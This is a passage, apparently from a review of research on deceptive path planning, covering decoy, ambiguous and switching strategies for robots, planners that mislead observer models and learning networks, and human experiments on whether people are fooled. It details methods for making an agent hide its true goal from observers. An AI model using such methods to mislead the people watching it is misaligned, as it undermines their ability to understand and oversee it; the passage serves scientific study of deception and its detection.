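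The stricter definition is also odd, because if a robot visits a decoy and then takes the best route to its actual goal, every step after the decoy counts as truthful, even while the observer model still favours the decoy.

### Passing the decoy

A person watching the robot go via the decoy would probably be fooled for less time than the model predicts. In the example, the robot reaches the decoy after 5 units of travel and doesn't stop. Since there are only two candidates, the person can then rule out the decoy and identify the actual goal while the robot still has 6 units to go.

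The observer model cannot make this inference, because it uses only the robot's starting point and current position. After the robot has moved 1.5 units back from the decoy, the model still gives the decoy a probability of about 0.95. It doesn't favour the actual goal until the robot has passed (0, 4), 3 units from the end.

Masters and Sardina noticed this problem, and suggested that the direct route to the target point might fool a human for longer. The example supports them if we measure how close the robot gets to its goal before the goal becomes obvious. The 7-unit path up the midline leaves 3 units to travel after that point, and the 11-unit path via the decoy leaves 6. So the score of 100 per cent for going via the decoy, which already required the longest path, probably overstates how well it would work on people. Turning off just before the decoy would avoid this giveaway, though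 an attentive person might find the turn suspicious too.

Masters and Sardina limit their claims to a naive observer meeting the robot for the first time. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, which restates the radius result, concludes more pessimistically that deceptive behaviour may be hard to produce at all when the observer can see everything the robot does.

### Hiding on a limited budget

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, argue that the last deceptive point also ignores how much extra distance a robot can travel, and that Masters and Sardina's planner exploits only one decoy at a time. In their approach, the user sets a maximum path length and the planner looks for the path with the most total deception.

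On an 11-by-11 grid, with paths allowed the same length as Masters and Sardina's shorter routes, the planner found fully deceptive paths when it favoured a decoy or combined that with keeping the observer uncertain. When it aimed only for uncertainty, the path began with a loop and revealed the goal for the last two-fifths of its length. The objective also rewards distance travelled, which may explain the loop.

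If the robot in the running example has a limited path length, its best strategy is to go up the midline and turn toward its goal in time to arrive within the limit.

| Path length allowed | Extra length | Where the robot leaves the midline | Progress before the goal shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 5.25 | 5% | (0, 1.03) | 0.78 |
| 5.50 | 10% | (0, 1.75) | 1.25 |
| 6.00 | 20% | (0, 2.75) | 1.75 |
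| 7.00 | 40% | (0, 4) | 2.00 |

The first few per cent of extra travel provide most of the concealment. Going from 20 to 40 per cent extra adds only a quarter of a unit. Hiding the goal for as long as possible therefore takes much more extra travel than hiding it for slightly less time.

### Uncertain travel and the efficiency the observer expects

Real robots rarely know exactly how long a route will take. Savas, Verginis and Topcu developed a planner for this situation in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022), and the deception cost that Suttle and colleagues use comes from their work. The planner treats the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns.

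The unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each place. The total to minimise is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the deception cost of being in that place. One set of constraints makes the robot leave each place as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goals, and another makes it reach the actual goal with the highest possible probability. A standard solver can then find the best plan for the entire map, which gradient descent cannot guarantee.

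Another setting discounts the deception cost of places far from the start. With a stronger discount, lingering far away adds less to the total cost, so the robot takes longer detours.

The planner also needs a value for how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. Savas and colleagues represent this with a parameter α, which has the same effect as dividing every cost in the observer model by α. When α is close to zero, the observer expects a perfectly efficient robot and treats even a small detour as strong evidence about its goal. With a large α, the observer expects a lot of wasted movement and learns little from a detour.

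Halfway along the direct line in the running example, the actual goal has a probability of 0.92 with α = 1, but only 0.56 with α = 10. A larger α also weakens deception. A robot standing on the decoy lowers the actual goal's probability to 0.002 with α = 1, but only to 0.35 with α = 10. As α grows without limit, the observer expects purely random motion and the probabilities stay at their priors, so neither deceptive nor legible motion works.

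The radius stays at 3 throughout because dividing every cost by the same number doesn't change which goal ranks highest. A path can therefore have a very late last deceptive point and still barely affect what the observer believes.

Savas and colleagues showed how this affects a planned path in a small grid with obstacles. When α was 1 or less, the robot could deceive the observer without going near the decoy. It only had to stay off the shortest routes to its actual goal, because the observer expected a robot heading there to take one of them. With larger values, the robot had to move closer to the decoy to be convincing. Once α reached 20, the planner no longer produced a deceptive path and sent the robot along a shortest one.

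All this assumes that the robot knows α. Savas and colleagues suggest learning it from demonstrations, but they leave open how much worse a plan performs if the robot's model of the observer is wrong.

#### Deadlines in Manhattan

To test the planner at a larger scale, Savas and colleagues used the road network of Manhattan with real traffic speeds published by Uber. They paired each location with the time elapsed, in half-minute steps, so that the linear program could require the vehicle to reach its actual goal by a deadline with a probability of at least 0.8.

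With a limit of 30 minutes, the vehicle took a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the road network, as if heading for the decoy, before turning towards its actual goal. The planner and the observer model were the same in both cases. Under the tighter deadline, a detour would have made a late arrival too likely.

An observer who knew the deadline could also rule out any destination the vehicle could no longer reach in time. The observer model doesn't account for this, so a tight deadline might hurt deception even more than the Manhattan example suggests.

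In a simple grid, the step-by-step planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* closely followed the route from the linear program, as long as its choices were not too random. It can also divide a budget among several robots. In one simulation, two robots shared a budget of 1,500 steps and could use up to 30 per cent of it for deception. When each step counted four times as much for one robot, the other made the larger detours.

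### Learned observers and other kinds of plan

All of these planners model the observer with a formula. Nichols (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained on 40,000 near-optimal paths to predict a vehicle's goal. The planner grows a tree of randomly sampled path segments and keeps improving the connections. It favors segments for which the network predicts a wrong goal.

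Nichols then tested the paths on a second network, trained on different examples. Averaged over the whole path, it picked the correct goal from five candidates 46 per cent of the time on near-optimal paths, but only 10 per cent of the time on deceptive ones. Random guessing would have scored 20 per cent, so the deceptive paths misled the network rather than just confusing it. They were at most 16 per cent longer than optimal. Paths from a purely random planner also lowered the network's accuracy, but they were 40 per cent longer than optimal.

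In another simulation, a pirate as fast as the vehicle raced towards whichever goal the network rated most likely. The vehicle reached its goal first in 53 per cent of runs with ordinary planning and in 75 per cent with deceptive planning.

Unlike the formula, this kind of network can use the whole path. However, it had been trained only on efficient paths, so it could not have learned what passing a decoy means. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept training their network on the deceptive paths, and fixed strategies soon stopped working.

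The trade-off between cost and concealment also appears in tasks that don't involve a route. Price and colleagues tested deceptive plans for stacking blocks, delivering parcels and collecting keys to open locked cells. Some of their methods use landmarks, which are things that every plan for a goal must achieve at some point, such as picking up a particular key. In one key-collecting problem, an optimal plan had a cost of 24. The cost rose to 48 when the robot first completed a different goal that needed most of the same keys, but only to 30 when it first collected just the shared keys.

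In the parcel problems, optimal plans had an average cost of 13.7, and a goal-recognition program failed to rank the actual goal first for 44 per cent of the plan. Completing a similar goal first raised this share to 90 per cent and the plan cost to 22.3. A lower-cost method went through a state roughly midway between the actual goal and the candidate goal nearest the start, much like the path up the midline. Its plan cost was 16.0, and the program failed to rank the actual goal first for 69 per cent of the plan. In all three kinds of task, plans with higher costs tended to be more deceptive.

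## Experiments on whether people are deceived

A path can score well on the observer model used to plan it and still fail to mislead a person. Researchers usually test this by showing people the first part of a motion, stopping it, and asking which goal the robot is heading for. Dragan and colleagues ran seven studies for their 2015 paper, the first five of which concern a single encounter. People produced deceptive motion themselves in studies 1 and 5, and watched it and guessed the goal in studies 2, 3 and 4.

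### How people choose to deceive

The planner imitates strategies from study 1, in which six novices and a senior animation designer drew paths for a disc on a screen, using 11 layouts. The starting layout had two goals close together and equally far from the robot. Most of the others changed one feature, such as the gap between the goals or the distance to them, and two had a third goal. For each layout, the novices drew the path they would normally expect, then a deceptive one, and explained how the robot should time its movement.

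Two coders sorted the novices' deceptive paths for the two-goal layouts and largely agreed. They classified 67 per cent as decoy paths, 14 per cent as switching paths and about 5 per cent as ambiguous paths. In another 7 per cent, the robot took the normal path to the decoy, without exaggerating, and then went to the actual goal. The remaining paths, including one that made the robot look broken, fitted none of these descriptions.

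These percentages come from only 54 drawings, made by six people for nine two-goal layouts, so 5 per cent is about three drawings. The novices also changed strategy from one layout to the next, mostly because they wanted to try something new. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which ideas came to mind than of which ones the novices thought would work best.

Most of the decoy paths (71 per cent) went over the top of the decoy, and many circled it first, which some of the novices called "hovering". The others passed underneath, which is shorter and closely resembles the planner's own path. Most of those who mentioned speed wanted the robot to dart to the actual goal at the end, before an observer could react, but others thought that fast movement looks deliberate and that a slow robot seems unsure where it is going.

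For the starting layout, the animator drew an alternative to the path that lines up with the decoy before heading for it. In the alternative, the robot's goal stayed ambiguous for most of the way, then the robot moved towards the decoy and could then waver between the goals. The animator judged the path that lines up with the decoy first to be more deceptive because an observer would be wrong about the goal for longer and with more confidence.

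In study 5, six other people tried to deceive with their own arms, reaching for objects on a table while a motion-capture system recorded them. Three exaggerated the reach towards the wrong object and changed direction just before touching it. One first lined up a hand with the wrong object, as the animator's robot had done, and one relied more on leaning the torso than on moving the arm. The sixth worried that exaggeration would look suspicious and reached normally for the wrong object. The exaggerated reaches looked much like the planner's motion for a robot arm. Study 5 did not test whether such movement deceives anyone, because nobody watched the reaches and guessed the goal. It is evidence only that the planner moves as some people would.

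### A planned path against hand-drawn ones

In Study 2, Dragan and colleagues tested four paths on viewers: a straight line, the planner's decoy path, a novice's hovering path and the animator's path. They recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 234 who answered a control question correctly. Each person watched one clip of the disc, chose which of the two goals it was heading for and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The clips stopped at one of three moments: just after the disc on the animator's path had lined up with the decoy, when the disc on the novice's path had begun to hover, or near the end, when the disc had started towards the actual goal on every path. About 20 people saw each combination of path and stopping point.

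The straight line misled very few viewers early on, and the robot's goal became clearer as it advanced. Averaged over the three stopping points, each deceptive path misled significantly more people than the straight line. All three deceptive paths worked very well at the middle stopping point, by which time the robot had moved steadily towards the decoy.

The animator's path was less convincing at the early stopping point. The animator intended the sideways slide to make it obvious that the robot had chosen the decoy, but viewers thought the robot was "veering back to the right", towards the actual goal.

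The biggest differences came near the end. By then, 65 per cent of those who saw the planner's path picked the actual goal, and this was the only clip of a deceptive path that did not mislead significantly more people than the straight line. The hovering path still worked very well, and it was the only deceptive path whose effectiveness had not dropped significantly by then.

Dragan and colleagues attribute the planner's weakness to its smooth motion. The robot has to curve back gradually, and viewers noticed it turning. The hovering robot stayed around the decoy, and some viewers used the word "hover" in their comments, as the novice had. They seem to have taken the hovering as a sign of interest in that goal. The observer model cannot represent this because it ignores the route taken so far.

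Timing may also have helped. All the clips were based on paths that took the same total time, but the hand-drawn paths sped up and slowed down where their designers specified, while the planner's waypoints were evenly spaced in time. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the hovering path's shape from that of its timing. Masters and Sardina noticed that a robot reveals that a decoy is not its goal when it reaches the decoy and keeps going. Either the path's shape or its timing could also help with this problem. While the robot is still circling, a viewer cannot yet rule the decoy out.

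Overall, the planner's path did about as well as the professional animator's. An equivalence test that allowed a difference of 0.1 in the rate of wrong guesses gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for concluding that the two were equivalent.

### Which strategy misleads people most

In study 3, Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people online, kept 313, and showed each of them part of a decoy, ambiguous or switching path. Each clip stopped at one of six evenly spaced moments. The decoy strategy caused the most wrong guesses, followed by the ambiguous strategy and then switching, and all the differences were statistically significant.

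The answers also changed over time roughly as the observer model predicts. The share of correct guesses fell as the decoy path went on, stayed near half for the ambiguous path, and rose and fell for the switching path. The decoy and ambiguous paths deceived people more than the model predicted, and the switching path deceived them less. Dragan and colleagues suspect that where the clips stopped affected the switching result, since a clip that stops just after the robot leans towards the actual goal makes the strategy look weak.

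Some viewers judged the switching path by the robot's latest movement, while others chose the side where it had spent more time. Two people could therefore watch the same clip and reach opposite conclusions, which a planner using the observer model could not predict.

Viewers asked to choose between two goals have to pick one even if they have no idea, and they will then be right half the time. So if half the answers for the ambiguous path are wrong, everyone may be unsure, or half the viewers may be firmly deceived. Confidence ratings help to distinguish these cases, and some viewers of the ambiguous path were very sure of their answer.

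For this reason, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, criticised asking for a single guess midway. They had 60 students watch a simulated robot and move a slider between its two possible goals throughout each run. The error was the slider's average distance from the actual goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first round it averaged 0.57, significantly but not greatly above the 0.5 that a student would score by leaving the slider in the middle. The program chose among decoy, switching, ambiguous and direct paths, so the average includes some students who saw honest motion and does not show that the decoy strategy works poorly on people.

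The decoy strategy also worked better than the ambiguous one in a later experiment with several robots. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) planned the movements of a team that had to split evenly between two of three goals on a grid. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, another online platform, and used the answers of 317. Participants saw five sample paths, revealed in stages, then guessed which two goals the team would occupy and rated their confidence. They scored the full rating if both answers were right, half of it if one was right, and minus the rating if both were wrong. Scores were lower for the ambiguous paths than for ordinary ones and lowest for the decoy paths, especially before step 16 of 20.

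Chen and colleagues also found that people did better on ordinary, non-deceptive paths when the goals were close to the start. The result held when they mirrored the layout for another 315 people, so it was not due to a preference for one side of the screen. They concluded that viewers favour nearby goals, but noted that the paths to the more distant pair of goals passed close to a last deceptive point, which could explain the lower scores.

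If people do favour nearby goals, the standard observer model doesn't account for it, because it initially treats near and far goals as equally likely unless the planner gives them different priors. A decoy near the start would then be easier to make convincing than the model predicts. In this experiment the actual goals were the nearer pair, so any such preference should have helped viewers identify the actual goal, but the deceptive paths still lowered their scores.

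### Viewers' explanations for a robot arm

Study 4 repeated the basic test with a real robot arm. Dragan and colleagues recruited 120 people on Mechanical Turk, who saw the arm on a screen, not in person. Each person saw part of either a direct reach or the planner's deceptive reach for one of two bottles. The deceptive reach caused far more wrong guesses about the target than the direct reach did. The point at which the motion stopped had no significant effect.

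Viewers mostly relied on the direction of the movement and how close the hand was to each bottle. A few mentioned the angle of the hand, the elbow or the robot's gaze. Those who were fooled generally reasoned from efficiency, as the observer model assumes. Several seem to have judged efficiency by imagining their own arm. One wrote, "If it were me, that's the one I would be going for."

When the arm changed course, viewers made up mechanical reasons for its movement. One thought the jerk to the left was an adjustment the arm needed before it could move right. Another believed the robot was trying to get "the correct angle and hand opening". These viewers had seen evidence that the decoy was not the goal, but they did not suppose that anything had tried to mislead them. A person can therefore correct a false belief about the robot's goal without learning that the robot deceives.

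A few people picked the right bottle from the start, also for mistaken reasons. One argued that the arm had moved far enough forward to swing round to the other bottle, which is not how its joints work. A viewer can therefore answer correctly while misinterpreting the motion.

An unfamiliar arm probably allows more such explanations than a disc, because a disc has no joints or grip to adjust. This might make the arm's deception harder to recognise, but Dragan and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

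### Obstacles and additional goals

Savas and colleagues tested their linear-programming planner on people in two layouts with obstacles. They expected it to beat gradient descent there, because gradient descent can miss a much better route elsewhere on the map.

The first experiment used a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. Savas and colleagues compared their planner's path with one from gradient descent, one via the decoy, and the shortest path. Each of 320 Mechanical Turk workers saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one path, chose a goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

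The linear-programming path caused wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the gradient-descent path. The path via the decoy also caused significantly more wrong guesses than those two. The linear-programming and decoy paths still caused wrong guesses at the halfway point, whereas viewers of the gradient-descent path identified the actual goal with high confidence after seeing more than the first quarter.

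The factor of ten is large partly because the shortest path misled so few people. The factor of two better measures what the new planner adds, though it comes from a single layout in which Savas and colleagues expected their method to do well. They also cut each path at a fraction of its own length, so the comparison ignores the extra travel in a longer detour. A robot that takes a long detour can therefore appear to hide its goal for just as long as one that takes a short detour.

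The second experiment had four possible goals and 240 participants. Linear programming easily beat the method of going via the decoy, which always picks the decoy nearest to the actual goal and therefore took the shortest path in this layout. Linear programming did not beat gradient descent on the main measure, the share of wrong guesses, or on confidence in those guesses, although Savas and colleagues had predicted that it would.

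The two methods differed only when participants also named the second most likely goal. Linear programming was significantly more deceptive if a person counted as deceived only when both answers were wrong. With gradient descent, people often ranked a decoy first but the actual goal second. This would matter if, for example, a guard could watch two doors at once. Linear programming, the newer method, showed no advantage against an observer who can act on only one guess.

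Someone guessing at random is wrong half the time with two goals and three-quarters of the time with four, so the rates of wrong guesses in the two experiments are not directly comparable. In both, as in the studies by Dragan and colleagues, viewers knew every possible goal in advance. A person who meets a robot in a corridor may not know the possible goals. They might form no belief about its destination, or might think of a place that the planner never considered. Experiments with two to four marked goals cannot show how often this happens.

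### Viewers who expect deception

People who watched the clips in studies 2 to 4 had no reason to suspect that the robot would try to trick them. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) reports a test in which 69 Mechanical Turk workers knew that the agent might hide its destination. Each worker judged 38 clips of routes across maps with three or five possible goals. Some routes were honest, while others kept several goals plausible or included "irrational" stretches that made little progress towards any goal.

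After a quarter of the route, the participants' accuracy was close to chance. The deceptive routes were still misleading them after three-quarters, by which point a goal-recognition program that did not account for deception had, on average, recovered. Hiding the goal worked better with five possible goals than with three. However, some of the irrational routes were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

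The participants also misread the honest routes. Early on, they gave some wrong goal a higher probability, on average, than the actual one. The warning may have led them to distrust the goal that looked most likely, or the best route around obstacles may be hard for a person to see, even though a program can calculate it easily. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone received the warning.

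Chen and colleagues told half their participants about the deception beforehand and the other half only afterwards. They expected the warning to help, but it had no consistent effect on scores for either the decoy or the ambiguous paths. A general warning may be of little use in a single encounter because the viewer still does not know which movements to distrust. A robot that appears to head left might be pretending, or it might really be going left. To work out its real goal reliably, the viewer would need to know the robot's strategy.

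This makes the lack of suspicion in the earlier experiments a less serious limitation, but the evidence is limited. Chen and colleagues had about 40 people in each group, who looked at paths on a grid. In the test where everyone received a warning, participants earned four dollars for the whole task and had little incentive to answer correctly. A guard or competitor with something to lose might examine the motion more carefully.

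### People in the same room as the robot

A person facing a robot has to judge its motion while the robot is still moving, and often while the person is moving too. Few experiments test people under these conditions. In study 6, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people try to grab a bottle before a deceptive robot arm reached it, mainly to learn how the experience changed their opinion of the robot.

A larger test used a game in which a wheeled robot tries to knock over one of four towers. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people play, one at a time, against a robot 115 centimetres tall on a field four metres square. A player could capture a tower by pressing its button for ten seconds in total, or defend one by standing in the robot's way. The robot won if any tower fell.

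De Oliveira and colleagues compared three groups of 26 players. For the first group, the robot always headed openly for its target. For the second, it sometimes followed a preset feint, either driving up the middle between two towers or heading for the wrong one before turning. For the third, it drove to a chosen point, then turned sharply and accelerated towards its real target. The researchers did not tell the players about the feints, though some players may have watched earlier games.

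Most players beat the honest robot. Players and the robot won about equally often when it used the preset feints, and the robot won most games when it used the sharp turn. These results are the best evidence that deceptive motion can change what people do, as well as the answers they give after watching a clip. They don't show exactly what players believed, because nobody asked them during the game which tower they expected the robot to attack. Some of the robot's wins with the sharp turn may also have come from its agility, since a player who was never fooled could still have been too slow to cross the field.

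The most recent face-to-face experiment concerned an object's position rather than a robot's destination. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built an arm that imitates street vendors who tease customers by pulling an ice cream cone away. A sensor tracked the person's hand, and the arm performed five tricks, such as swinging the cone through a large arc just before the person could grasp it. Each of the 90 people in the analysis experienced one teasing handover and one direct handover, and nobody mentioned deception to them beforehand. They rated the teasing handover as much more deceptive.

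Such a rating differs from a wrong guess because people who call a motion deceptive have recognised the trick. The viewers in study 4 who gave mechanical explanations for the arm's motion had not. Players in the tower game also noticed the feints. Those who faced the feinting robot were much more likely than those who faced the honest one to agree that their robot had feinted, yet they won less often. A feint in a fast game has to work only for a moment, because a player who recognises it a second later may already be too far from the tower to defend it.

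## Repeated encounters and observers who learn

With only two goals, a robot that always uses the decoy strategy reveals its actual goal to anyone who has noticed the pattern. Dragan and colleagues examined this problem in study 7, the last of their 2015 experiments, and began by treating repeated deception as a game.

### Lying half the time

In each round, the robot either lies by moving as if towards the decoy or is truthful by moving legibly towards its actual goal. The person either trusts the movement or distrusts it and picks the other goal. If the person guesses correctly, they gain 1 point and the robot loses 1. A wrong guess does the reverse.

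| | Robot is truthful | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | person +1, robot −1 | person −1, robot +1 |
| Person distrusts | person −1, robot +1 | person +1, robot −1 |

Let p be the probability that the robot lies. Trusting then earns the person (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p points per round on average, and distrusting earns 2p − 1. A person who knows p chooses the better of the two and gains |1 − 2p|, which the robot loses. For example, if the robot lies 80 per cent of the time, it loses 0.6 points per round to someone who always distrusts it. The loss is zero only when p = ½, so the robot's safest plan is to lie half the time, in an unpredictable order. By the same reasoning, the person's safest plan is to trust half the time.

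With three equally likely goals, a habit of lying reveals less, because a person who knows about it can rule out only the goal the robot suggests. The robot's safest plan is to suggest each goal equally often, whatever its real goal, which means being truthful a third of the time.

With two goals, an observer who has fully adapted to the half-and-half mix has an even chance of being right. The ambiguous strategy of moving up the middle gives the same odds, so the mix hides the goal no better in the long run. The mix does not clearly reduce travel distance either, although the game ignores distance. In the running example, the deceptive path through (−2.5, 2) is 81 per cent longer than the direct line and the legible path through (2.5, 2) is 5 per cent longer, so an even mix averages 43 per cent extra. Going up the midline to (0, 4), the last point where the robot can still hide its goal,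 adds 40 per cent.

### Six rounds with people

The mix might still do better than the ambiguous strategy while people are learning. To test this, Dragan and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 51 who passed a control question. Each person watched a disc use one strategy in six different layouts. One group always saw the decoy strategy and another always saw the ambiguous one. A third group saw a lie in the first round, when nobody had reason to expect it, and a half-and-half mix of lies and legible motion after that. Each clip stopped halfway so the person could guess the disc's goal, then played to the end to show the actual goal.

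In round one, the decoy strategy fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous strategy fooled about 40 per cent. By round six, the decoy strategy fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous one. Over all six rounds, the mixed strategy caused significantly more wrong guesses than either of the others. The ambiguous strategy succeeded about 50 per cent of the time overall, and the decoy strategy slightly less often. The difference between those two was not significant, perhaps because there were only about 17 people per group and few rounds.

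The mixed group's answers suggest that the mix worked because a couple of honest movements were enough to keep the later lies believable. The group saw lies in rounds one, two and four and legible motion in rounds three and five. In round six the movement was another lie, and they still tended to believe it. By then the decoy group had seen five lies in a row, and many of them had stopped believing the disc's movement.

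The mixed strategy's lead is probably due in part to the particular sequence, though. Four of its six movements were deceptive, so someone who believed every movement would have been wrong 67 per cent of the time. A sequence with more honest rounds would have fooled that person less often. Dragan and colleagues expected the lead over the ambiguous strategy to disappear over many more rounds, as people came to trust the robot only half the time.

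### An observer that retrains after every route

Six rounds are too few to show what happens when both sides keep adapting. Cao and colleagues simulated 400 rounds on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells. The observer was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They first trained it on shortest paths, so it began as a naive observer. In each round, it received roughly the first half of a route and assigned a probability to each of five possible goals. It then received the full route and the actual goal, and adjusted its parameters slightly.

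Two existing planners that keep several goals plausible did well at first, because the network had no prior examples of deceptive motion. But their routes hardly changed from round to round, and the network learned which early movements went with which goal. By the last round, it identified their goals early in the route.

The planner can learn too. Cao and colleagues built a simple version that received the network's probabilities after each round and adjusted its behaviour to lower the probability of the actual goal. This planner also lost ground to the observer, because each adjustment responded to the observer as it had been in the round just finished, and the observer had changed by the next round.

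Their own planner, DeMP, adds a second, slower kind of learning. It adjusts its behaviour after each round, as the simple version does, but after every second round it also changes the starting point for these adjustments, so that the adjusted behaviour will work better against the observer as it is by then. Its reward for reaching the goal is larger if the network gave that goal a low probability, and it receives a penalty if the network's probabilities are far from equal. Over the 400 rounds, DeMP kept the probability of the actual goal lower than any other planner did. DeMP's routes were slightly longer than the other planners' routes and became more varied over time, while those of the simple learning planner stayed much alike.

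In a separate test, simulated pirates chased the robot by heading for whichever goal the observer's network rated most likely. The test used networks and planners saved after 50, 200 and 400 rounds. The pirates caught the robot more often at each later stage with every planner, including DeMP, though the capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP.

It is also unclear how much DeMP anticipates the observer. The mathematical argument that it does relies on a second-order term, which describes how a change in the robot's route would change what the observer learns. To save computation, the program uses a first-order approximation, which omits this term. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from varying the routes, which would make any fixed pattern harder to learn.

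The experiment also gave the planner information that a real robot would rarely have. A guard does not usually reveal a guess after every encounter, let alone a probability for each of five doors, though a robot might infer something from where the guard goes. The observer was also limited to one small update per round, based only on the latest route. People might learn faster. In study 7, many seem to have worked out within six rounds that the disc's motion was always deceptive. The network could learn such a rule only gradually, from lists of coordinates. Nobody has tested DeMP against people or outside simulated environments.

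### Observers who can intervene

The pirates acted on their guesses, which changes what the robot needs to achieve. Suttle and colleagues studied this problem with an observer who can block one part of a map. The observer chooses the blockage that gives the robot's trip the highest average cost, weighting the cost of reaching each goal by that goal's probability.

Suppose two goals are each 10 steps away, and an observer who wants to delay the robot can block the way to one of them, which lengthens that trip to 20 steps. If the observer gives the left-hand goal a probability of 0.6, they expect an average trip of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 steps from blocking the left and 14 from blocking the right, so they block the left. If the robot is going right, its trip still takes 10 steps. Raising the observer's belief from 0.6 to 0.98 would not have changed the choice, so a robot that takes a long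 detour to be more convincing wastes the extra steps.

Ordinary deceptive planners waste effort in this way. On one of Suttle and colleagues' maps, they took detours to suggest goals that none of the available blockages could affect. Deception made the most difference when the observer acted between steps 1 and 5 on one map and between steps 19 and 30 on the other. At other times the results were mixed, and on the first map the ordinary planners did better.

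This observer doesn't learn. An observer who had noticed that the robot always leans left before going right would block the right, and the robot would then face the same game as in study 7. The pirate experiment doesn't test such an observer either, because Cao and colleagues stopped both sides from learning during the chase. So neither experiment shows how deception would fare against an opponent who learns and intervenes at the same time.

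### Recognising a single deceptive movement

An observer who learns from outcomes has to be fooled at least once, so it would be better to notice something wrong with a movement while it is still happening.

One possible sign is wasted effort. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give the example of a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes makes sense for one of the dishes but is wasted effort for the other two. Heating the oven makes no sense for any of them, so an observer can call it irrational without knowing which dish the cook intends to make.

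They found that a widely used goal-recognition formula handles such behaviour badly. In one example, an agent set off towards one of three goals and then walked in circles. With one setting, the formula gave the leading goal a probability of 0.42 when the agent first reached the place where it began circling, and 0.48 by its tenth visit, so movements that carried no information had raised the probability. When another agent zigzagged, the formula with its standard setting gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few steps later, gave a different goal more than 0.99.

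Their remedy starts by measuring how rational the behaviour has been:

R = the highest value, over all goals G, of (lowest cost of reaching G) / (lowest cost of reaching G by a route that includes the observed motion)

R is 1 if the agent is on a best route to at least one goal, and it falls as the motion becomes wasteful for all of them. The probability of each goal is then

P(G | motion so far) ∝ exp(−R^γ · extra cost of the observed motion if G is the goal)

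The constant γ sets how quickly confidence drops. As R falls, the goals' probabilities become more equal, but their order stays the same. In the circling example, with γ = 2, the leading goal's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.58 after one circle and to 0.34 by the tenth visit, close to the one-third expected from random guessing. Masters and Sardina suggest that a system could warn of possible deception when its confidence falls below a set level.

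The new formula also uses the route already travelled, which does not affect the basic observer model. The table shows the formula applied to the running example, with γ = 2.

| Robot's position and route | R | Probability of actual goal, basic model | Probability of actual goal, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), on the direct line | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (0, 4), straight up the middle | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
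| (−3, 4), straight to the decoy | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (−1.5, 4), on the way back from the decoy | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

A robot that drives straight to the decoy looks perfectly rational all the way there. R falls only once the robot has passed the decoy, and the decoy is still the more likely goal under the formula then, though by less. The ambiguous path lowers R much sooner, although the robot has not suggested anything false. R also does not distinguish deceptive motion from legible motion. The legible path through (2.5, 2) and the deceptive path through (−2.5, 2) both have an R of 0.95 at those points, because they exaggerate by the same amount.

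People may not treat wasted movement as a warning of deception. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses experiments in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer when the motion was optimal.

An observer can also learn how a particular agent normally behaves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate model for each goal on examples of the agent going there. If someone always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, the system can infer that they are probably not going there when they set off east. In a test with six goals and an agent that made pointless turns, this approach scored 0.84 out of 1 after seeing 30 per cent of the route, compared with 0.57 for a system that assumed optimal behaviour. Elhadad and colleagues did not test their system on agents that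 try to deceive, but an observer could use past encounters to learn the habits of a robot that always exaggerates towards a decoy. A robot that deceives at random half the time would be much harder to learn.

#### Feints in sport

People who regularly face deceptive movement can become good at spotting it. Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006), in *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, showed 14 skilled and 14 novice rugby players videos of a runner about to change direction, sometimes with a feint. The feints fooled the novices but not the skilled players. Both groups were more confident when the runner feinted, so confidence did not protect players from being fooled.

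Exaggeration may explain the extra confidence. *The role of movement exaggeration in the anticipation of deceptive soccer penalty kicks* (Smeeton and Williams, 2012) compared deceptive kicks with ordinary ones and with honest kicks that the kicker exaggerated. Players watched videos that stopped at different moments, from 240 milliseconds before the foot met the ball to 80 milliseconds after. They were overconfident about the deceptive kicks. At 80 milliseconds before contact, less skilled players' confidence was related to their accuracy for both honest and deceptive exaggerated kicks, but not for ordinary ones. These players seem to have read exaggerated movements differently from ordinary ones, whether or not the kicker meant to deceive. A robot using the decoy strategy relies on the same kind of exaggeration.

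Skilled players may also protect themselves by waiting. *Don't bite!* (Warren-West, Jackson and Hiley) cites a suggestion that experts start moving later to gather more information first. In *Earlier detection facilitates skilled responses to deceptive actions* (Warren-West, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), rugby players moved to intercept a life-size runner on a screen and also said which way the runner would finally go. Detecting the deception earlier helped skilled players respond. However, *Seeing the Bigger Picture* points out that being good at reading early movements also gives a skilled opponent something to exploit.

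#### What a body gives away

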